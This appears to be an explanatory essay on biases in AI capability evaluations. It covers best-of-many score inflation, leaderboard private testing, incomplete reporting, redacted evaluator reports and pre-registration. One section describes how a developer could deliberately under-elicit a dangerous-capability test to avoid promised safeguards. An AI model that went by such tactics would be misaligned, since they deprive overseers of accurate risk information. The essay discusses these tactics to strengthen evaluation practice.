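In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) faced this inflation on a larger scale. They wanted to know how well 21 models could do as a group if each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They ran each model ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering programming, science, medicine and other subjects.

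The obvious method is to find the model with the most correct answers out of ten on each question, and then average those results. But suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance on some question. The luckiest of them will get about 7.9 out of ten right on average, so the method gives 79% for a question on which no model can do better than 50%. Fowler and colleagues approximate the error as

σ √(2 ln *L* / *G*)

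where *L* is the number of models, *G* is the number of attempts by each, and σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt. In this example the approximation is too high (39 points, when the true error is 29), but it shows that the error grows with more models and shrinks with more attempts.

The researchers correct for this inflation in two ways. The first is to calculate the estimate with increasing numbers of attempts, up to ten. The estimate falls as the number of attempts grows, and they extrapolate the curve to the level it would reach with unlimited attempts. The second, which resembles item response theory, gives each question a difficulty and a topic, gives each model an aptitude for each topic, and uses all the data to estimate every model's chance of success. The highest estimated chance then replaces the highest observed success rate, which luck can inflate. Extrapolating from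 ten attempts is risky, because in simulations the curve took a predictable shape only after about 50. The researchers therefore tested their methods on artificial data with known answers.

On the real benchmarks, the uncorrected method overstated accuracy by only 1.2% on average, probably because most models either nearly always or nearly never get a given question right. The overstatement was larger on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the correction lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. Even after correction, choosing the ideal model for each question would raise average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Averaged over the benchmarks, this would remove 54% of the best single model's errors.

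The paper's subtitle has a more striking figure, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is the reduction in errors when all 21 models also attempt every question ten times and a perfect, free judge picks out a correct answer whenever one exists. This is an extreme form of pass@*k*, and on average it cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Like any pass@*k* score, it also counts lucky guesses as successes.

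### Reasons to want a low score

A company launching a product wants a high score, but on a test for dangerous abilities it may prefer a low one, because a high score could delay the launch or require expensive safeguards.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model succeeds at more than half of a set of hacking tasks. The model gets 35% with a plain scaffold, and two more weeks of work would raise this to 60%. The developer can stop after the first day and report 35% without hiding any result, since it never obtained the higher score. A held-out set of tasks would confirm the 35%. This kind of weak elicitation is therefore harder to detect than cherry-picking, and readers can suspect it only if they know how little the developer tried. A score inflated by luck matters less here, because in a test for dangerous abilities it at least errs on the side of caution.

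A developer's wording can also be selective. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and the figure was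 an estimate of research speed, not a test score. Even so, Anthropic chose the more reassuring of two fair descriptions of 1.97, "less than two" and "about two".

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways of producing misleading results, nearly all of which fall short of fraud. Many raise the researcher's own score. In one experiment, picking the best of 10,000 random starting points for training raised accuracy on an image benchmark by 1.82% without improving the method. The choice of testing software can matter more. Meta's Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on a well-known knowledge test under one program than under others, because the programs laid out the questions slightly differently.

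Other practices lower somebody else's score. Leech and colleagues call it "nerfing" when researchers put less effort into a competitor's system than into their own. When Google launched Gemini, for example, it compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote among 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. Leech and colleagues also list critics of AI who quietly tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. These examples show that the practices exist, but Leech and colleagues do not estimate how common they are.

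Leech and colleagues also write that it is "essentially never acceptable" to optimise any part of an evaluation procedure, and they count choosing the best prompt afterwards as a questionable practice. In its elicitation guidelines, METR tells evaluators to improve the prompt. The two positions can be reconciled because Leech and colleagues are mainly concerned with comparisons. If researchers tune one system for a month and another for an hour, they can't tell which is better. METR wants to know what a single system can do, and a better prompt helps to answer that, as long as the evaluators score it on fresh tasks. Evaluators make a mistake if they then rank that score against the scores of systems that were tuned less.

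### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Software turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, using a formula much like the one in item response theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of their direct comparisons.

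*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish a score for only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

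"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the advantage of testing several versions of a model by simulating a family of models with an average score of 1200. The main text reports that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten. The paper also describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, in which the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

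LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the size of the advantage. In LMArena's analysis, a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error.

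The margin of error was indeed about 21 points either way for each copy, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from this kind of noise. That margin implies a standard error of nearly 11 points, so the best of 20 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. This inflation shrinks as votes accumulate, which helps to explain LMArena's lower figure. A gain of 50 points would require real differences between the versions, so the company would partly be choosing a model that voters do prefer, which LMArena considers a useful service.

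Votes cast after a model's release work like a held-out set, because they played no part in choosing the version. LMArena therefore plans to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model receives another 2,000 votes, if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. This addresses luck in choosing the version, but a company that tests more versions also collects more of the visitors' requests and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence about the live site. If the effect does carry over, new votes won't remove it, because the new visitors ask the same kinds of questions.

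Fresh votes also don't reveal the results that companies kept private. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address this. If a company needed 27 attempts to get one good score, the other 26 scores would help people judge how reliably it builds useful models. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

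### What published results leave out

Academic researchers have less to gain from a high score than companies do, but many of their papers understate what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 papers, about a third of them in medicine, that tested language models on practical tasks. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the rate since September 2024. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

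Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so the auditors assumed a date 180 days before publication. This assumption matters a good deal, because the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the smaller figure may not hold for the rest.

Testing old models would do less harm if readers knew about it, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small, outdated model without tools. The auditors checked the full text of 3,052 papers for every setting that applied to the model, such as the prompt, the tools and whether it reasoned before answering. Only 36 papers, or 1.18%, reported them all. That share rose from 0.6% for 2023 to 3% for 2026.

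A sceptic of AI could get a negative result by choosing a weak model. The auditors had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models further behind the best available, but they found no such link. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. Slow publication, the price of the newest models and careless reporting could all produce a large gap even if nobody chose a model to get a particular result, though the audit does not separate these causes.

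Results from companies and leaderboards have similar omissions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Every agent test lacked a description of the plan and limits the agent worked under. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

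Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the researchers' software did not process, since it relies on leaderboards, standard testing programs and volunteers, but few readers will track them down. It is also hard to check a score against anyone else's, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison ignores sampling error.

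### What a full report contains

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by the international network of government institutes. It recommends that evaluators state, at a minimum, what question the test is meant to answer, how they measured performance, which version and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest.

Following this list would prevent many of the omissions that Reuel and colleagues found. It doesn't explicitly include the set-ups that evaluators tried and abandoned, which a reader needs in order to judge a maximal score. Evaluators also need to disclose any results they exclude. Suppose the accounting system repairs 40 of 50 held-out faults, and the evaluators then drop six of the ten failures because the test software crashed. The score rises from 80% to 91%. The exclusions may be justified, but a reader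 can't tell unless the evaluators publish both scores and explain the crashes. It would also help to know whether the software crashed during any of the successful repairs.

| What to report | At the accounting company | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every set-up tried | All ten scaffolds, with their scores on the tuning faults | How far luck could have raised the best score |
| Budgets | Tokens and attempts per fault, and the engineers' working time | Which customers the score applies to, and whether the search was thorough |
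| Failures | The record of each failed repair, with the apparent cause | Whether the system or the test was at fault |
| Exclusions and repeat runs | The six dropped faults, any runs the engineers repeated, and the score with and without these changes | Whether later decisions raised or lowered the score |

Readers could use the same table to spot both kinds of bias. They would be less impressed by a launch announcement that reported the best result from 40 scaffolds, and would take less comfort from a danger test that found little risk after a day's work with one scaffold.

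Leech and colleagues consider whether full reporting would be enough by itself. In theory, it would make every questionable practice visible, but supplements can run to hundreds of pages, and developers rarely disclose their training data, so readers often can't tell whether a model has memorised the answers. A list of ten scaffolds and their scores, however, is short enough to read, and if the evaluators file a plan in advance, readers can compare the list with it.

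Some details are dangerous to publish. ISED Canada recommends withholding test questions about weapons, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and a large share of any test set that developers might train on. Evaluators can still describe how they built the test and what kinds of questions it contains. They can also give fuller reports to governments and other trusted institutions, and tell the developer about specific weaknesses.

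### Who controls publication

Evaluators can report in full only if the developer lets them, because many of the most important tests involve unreleased models and confidential records. A developer that can block publication can withhold a whole study, just as a company on Chatbot Arena withheld a bad score.

Anthropic and OpenAI set new terms for outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic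 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The right to remove details from a report can matter almost as much as the right to block its publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts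 as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR was also allowed to disclose the cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, as they would if an evaluator listed the tasks it had excluded. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one the evidence supports, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

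Cuts on this scale are not inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The later study dealt more directly with how Anthropic develops its models, information a competitor would want.

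A developer with good reason to keep evidence from the public can still show it to a second group of evaluators. ISED Canada's advice on trusted institutions would allow this. A government institute could read the unredacted version of METR's assessment and publish a short statement on whether it interprets the evidence the same way. The institute would need the right to publish even if it disagreed with METR or the company.

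## What can pre-registration do for capability tests?

When the accounting company drops six crashed runs from its 50 held-out faults and its score rises from 80% to 91%, it may say that it always meant to exclude crashes. Readers can check that claim if the company pre-registered the study, because they can compare the report with a time-stamped plan that evaluators filed before they knew any results.

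### From drug trials to psychology

Medicine adopted pre-registration first. Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval* recounts that many drug companies hid or played down evidence of failure and side effects because they profit when a trial shows that a drug works. Most countries now require companies to register the methods and analysis of a clinical trial in advance. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries.

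Psychologists adopted pre-registration too, after finding that many of their published results did not hold up. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on repeats of published psychology experiments. It found that 97% of the original experiments had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large.

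Much of the blame fell on p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get at least one "discovery" with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Investigators found that Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which published findings about plate sizes and cartoon stickers, had often reanalysed data until an effect appeared. Journals retracted 18 papers, and Wansink resigned. Related errors include inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results and reporting only the outcomes that came out well.

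Vaccaro notes that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if registration reduces these errors. Some of the difference may arise because careful researchers are probably more willing to register.

Capability tests rarely depend on statistical significance, but evaluators can still change the scoring rule, exclude inconvenient runs or move the pass mark after seeing the score.

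### PREP-Eval's six phases

Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval, a step-by-step protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system, mainly for small and medium-sized teams. They based it on a widely used procedure for data-mining projects and added a registration step at the end of the third phase.

| Phase | What evaluators do | At the accounting company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system and the criteria for success, and list resources and risks | Decide whether the repair system deserves a customer trial |
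| 2. Evaluation design | Compare possible methods, justify a choice and specify the analysis | Choose the 200 old faults and define a successful repair |
| 3. Project plan | Set a timeline, collect comments and register the plan | File the plan before the engineers start tuning |
| 4. Data collection | Run a pilot, then the full test, and check the data | Try a few faults, fix the test software, then run the rest |
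| 5. Data analysis | Carry out the planned analysis and look into anything odd | Count repairs, then read the records of strange failures |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, write the final report and explain departures from the plan | Publish the score beside the original plan |

The registration records the choices from the first three phases, but evaluators may still change them. If a pilot shows that the hidden checks reject a correct repair, the engineers should correct the checks and record the change. Evaluators may also adjust the analysis if unexpected patterns appear in phase 5. At the end, they file the final report with the unaltered registration and explain each difference between the two.

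Evaluators can register their plans privately or publicly. Carro and colleagues prefer that someone comment on the plan, partly because this discourages people from running a study first and "registering" it afterwards. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the method, a team that has already collected its data can't make it.

Carro and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0* lists six worked examples, from searching for prompts that make GPT-3 write falsehoods to choosing between two face-recognition systems. Five apply the protocol to studies that other researchers had already completed, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that the protocol suits many kinds of evaluation, but they do not yet show that using it changes what evaluators find.

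### Six students and a test set

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) watched people use a registration form. Predictive modelling means training a program to forecast an outcome from data. It resembles elicitation because in both cases researchers try many versions and keep the best.

Researchers fill in the pre-registration form in two parts. They complete the first before any training, and it covers the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. They can then try as many models as they like. After choosing one, but before opening the test data, they complete the second part, where they describe the chosen model, say whether they have already seen the test data, and report any changes to their earlier answers.

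An earlier study of social media shows why the measure of success belongs in the first part of a pre-registration. If researchers predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, they can be right almost 100% of the time, largely because so few posts do. If they use the same data to predict the number of re-posts, they explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who hadn't committed to a measure in advance could try both and publish only the first result.

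Hofman and colleagues gave six doctoral students in machine learning 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several needed reminders to commit to a specific choice of data or measure. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and kept to it, even after coming to prefer using the most common answer. Another skipped the validation step, in which researchers compare candidate models on data separate from the final test data.

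The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described steps like adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, which would make the published score too high unless they reported every attempt. Two of these three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

Six students answering a hypothetical question can't show how common this is. But they were training to be specialists and had just heard why the test data should be used only once, so evaluators probably can't assume that people will follow that rule. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, calls the practice "an honor system". She also observes that published scores in machine learning are often close to a best case, while readers treat them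 as the performance they should expect.

### When another try costs a few cents

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro argues for pre-registering behavioural experiments on AI agents. Researchers in these experiments study how a model responds to a situation such as an economic game or a moral dilemma. They can vary the model, the wording, the randomness of the output, the treatment of refusals and much else.

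Vaccaro ran a simulation with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the effect is robust.

John Horton and colleagues argue that registration is of little use here. A study of people is expensive enough to discourage endless repetition, but an experiment on a model may take 30 seconds and cost a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else limits the search for a favorable result. Researchers who pool published studies now widely register their plans, though they too can redo their analysis at almost no cost.

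Horton's point still makes pre-registration hard to enforce, since a researcher can run every version of an experiment in an afternoon and register the one that worked best that evening. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Testing fifteen prompts is not wrong, but readers should know about it. A dishonest researcher can lie on the form, although the lie is then on record. Publishing the code does not solve this problem either, because it lets others repeat the final experiment without revealing the fourteen earlier prompts.

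Researchers can also register the whole range of versions in advance, with a rule for combining the results, and report all the results. This works well for measuring how a model usually responds, but researchers looking for its best performance have to be able to try new versions based on what works.

### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register an analysis of a model that has not yet been released. They finalise their procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the analysis on the first of those to be released. This makes it much harder to register after seeing the results.

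They are mainly concerned with studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, where a researcher could adjust the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. They tested the idea on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. Any set-up that labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written counted as a manipulated result. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, so any set-up that chose it at least 53% of the time counted as manipulated.

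The researchers tested 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used prompts that hinted at the wanted answer, and others used different settings or several items at once. Fourteen of the models came out before the researchers registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and six came out afterwards. For each manipulated result, the researchers checked whether the same configuration also produced a manipulated result on the next model.

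| Task | Manipulated results | Failed to carry over to the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In the registered part of the study, 6 of 7 manipulated results failed to carry over to the next model, xAI's Grok 4.20. All seven came from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released just before the filing and which the registration did not list among the earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this, so readers can check whether it matters. It doesn't seem to, because if GPT-5.3 is taken as the previous model instead, all five of its manipulated results also fail to carry over.

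Across all usable combinations of model and configuration, 12% produced a manipulated result on the peer reviews and 24% did on the food diaries, compared with carry-over rates of 26% and 27%. On the food diaries, then, a configuration that had misled once was hardly more likely than any other to do so again. Many of those 44 results may have been due to chance. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, and Thomas and colleagues note that a statistically significant result would require 59%. Only two of the 44 reached that level.

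The method still protects against manipulation, because the researcher gets one attempt instead of eleven. Four of the six later models produced a manipulated result under at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and then searched its configurations would often have found one. The method also detected genuine effects about as well as repeating the measurement on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

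This design is suited to testing whether a scaffold or prompt helps models in general. It is a poor way to find a single model's best performance, because a set-up tuned on older models may not suit the new one.

### Leaving the search free

A fixed plan seems poorly suited to elicitation. Engineers can't know in advance which scaffold will work best, so if they had to register one prompt, they would be testing their own guess. When the company's ten scaffolds differed in quality, the one chosen by the search was about 5 points better than a typical one, even on fresh faults. In a test for a dangerous ability, missing those 5 points could do more harm than the bias that the plan prevents.

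Evaluators can pre-register the limits of their search without specifying what they will try, as Hofman and colleagues did with their two-part form. Four commitments matter most. A budget shows readers how hard the team will try. A stopping rule keeps the team from ending the search as soon as a convenient score appears. A held-out set removes the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores, and a decision threshold prevents anyone from changing the pass mark afterwards. Vaccaro's template also allows rules for adapting a study partway through, such as switching to harder items if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

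A team may still discover a much better scaffold after the budget runs out. It can then publish a second score alongside the registered one, provided it measures the second on new faults. A higher second score doesn't contradict the first, because a maximal score is only a lower bound on capability.

Official guidance already recommends part of what pre-registration involves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a central recommendation is that evaluators begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes the draft's remark that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or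 worst-case behavior", so evaluators should also decide at this step whether they need maximal or typical performance. Documenting a purpose constrains evaluators less than registration does, because an evaluator who has written down "to help us choose a repair system" can still pick the threshold after seeing the score.

### A sample registration

The accounting company could file the following plan before its engineers begin tuning.

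| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the system repair faults like the 200 old ones with the best set-up the engineers can find? The result will not estimate how often it repairs faults for customers. |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of access. If the provider changes or withdraws the model before the final test, the team reports this and files a new plan. |
| Faults | A random draw assigns 4 faults to exploring, 146 to tuning and 50 to the final test. A colleague outside the team keeps the 50. |
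| Work so far | The engineers have tried three prompts on the 4 exploratory faults. |
| Search | Free. The engineers may use any prompt, tool, scaffold or further training on the tuning faults. They log every set-up and its score. |
| Budget | Two engineers for ten working days, and $20,000 of computing. |
| Stopping rule | The search ends when the time or the money runs out, and not before. If the best tuning score rose by more than 3 points in the last two days, the report says so. |
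| Second filing | Before anyone opens the 50 held-out faults, the team files the chosen set-up, the log and any changes to this plan. |
| Final test | One run per fault, with at most 1 million tokens. |
| Scoring | A repair counts if the program passes the hidden checks and a reviewer finds no cheating in the record. |
| Crashes | If the test software crashes, the team repeats the run once. A second crash counts as a failure. The team excludes no faults. |
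| Decision | With 40 or more repairs, the company starts a two-week trial with 5% of its customers. With 39 or fewer, it does not. |
| Report | The score and its margin of error, the log, all failed runs and every departure from the plan, whatever the result. |

The company can work out in advance how often the threshold will give the wrong result. A system that truly repairs 70% of such faults would reach 40 out of 50 about 8% of the time, and one that truly repairs 85% would fall short about 12% of the time. If those risks are too high, the company needs to add more held-out faults before it runs the test.

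Suppose the system repairs 39 faults, and an engineer then discovers that a faulty check rejected a correct fortieth repair. The company reports 39 as the registered result and 40 as a later correction. It may still go ahead with the trial if it explains why. Reporting both figures lets readers judge that explanation knowing that the correction came after a near miss.

A test for a dangerous ability would need different entries in its pre-registration. Counting a second crash as a failure would make the system look safer than it is, so the team should repair the software and complete the run. Somebody other than the developer should also approve the budget and the threshold, because a developer could register a two-day search, carry it out faithfully, and still miss most of what the model can do.

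### What a plan cannot fix

Many plans are too vague to constrain anyone. "The engineers will tune the system and report its accuracy" is compatible with almost any result. The students in the study by Hofman and colleagues slipped into similar wording until someone corrected them. A team could also register several plans privately and mention only the one that worked out. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period.

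AI models are also less stable than most objects of study. A provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording access dates and keeping complete logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the same model may perform differently depending on which company serves it, for example because one company has compressed it to save money. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. A good plan also covers models that can't be tested. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the six later models in the study by Thomas and colleagues, gave no usable results on the food diaries. The researchers had already registered a rule to discard any model with more than half of its outputs invalid.

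Publishing a plan can spoil the test if it contains the questions, because developers may end up training on them. Evaluators can keep the plan private until the test is over, or show it only to a trusted outsider. They can also publish how they chose the questions, along with a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. Tests meant for long-term use need to stay secret for longer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes how outside researchers can contribute datasets to NIST's blind testing programme, which keeps the datasets out of model training.

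Pre-registration doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a poor measure of success or unrepresentative data as easily as good ones. The accounting company could follow its plan exactly, count 45 repairs, and then learn that its own reviewers would reject half of them. Hullman thinks it is dangerous to treat registration itself as proof of good science. A registered score may well mislead more people than an unregistered one if they trust it more.

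### How far the practice has spread

Pre-registration is now common in the social sciences. Vaccaro reports more than 100,000 public registrations on the Open Science Framework alone. Machine-learning researchers tried it at workshops in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers accepted papers before the experiments took place. This stricter form, called a registered report, is harder to organise because it needs reviewers willing to judge a plan.

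Support for pre-registration in AI evaluation has so far grown faster than detailed instructions. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 set of recommendations that calls pre-registration a gold standard, similar advice for chemical and biological benchmarks, and a 2024 statement by UK AISI that it uses pre-registration to speed up its work without lowering quality. They found few details in any of these about how to do it. The International Network's glossary gives slightly more detail. It calls pre-registration best practice and describes evaluators reviewing and approving their experiments, and even draft reports, before they start setting up the model. But none of the numbered steps in the same document is about filing a plan.
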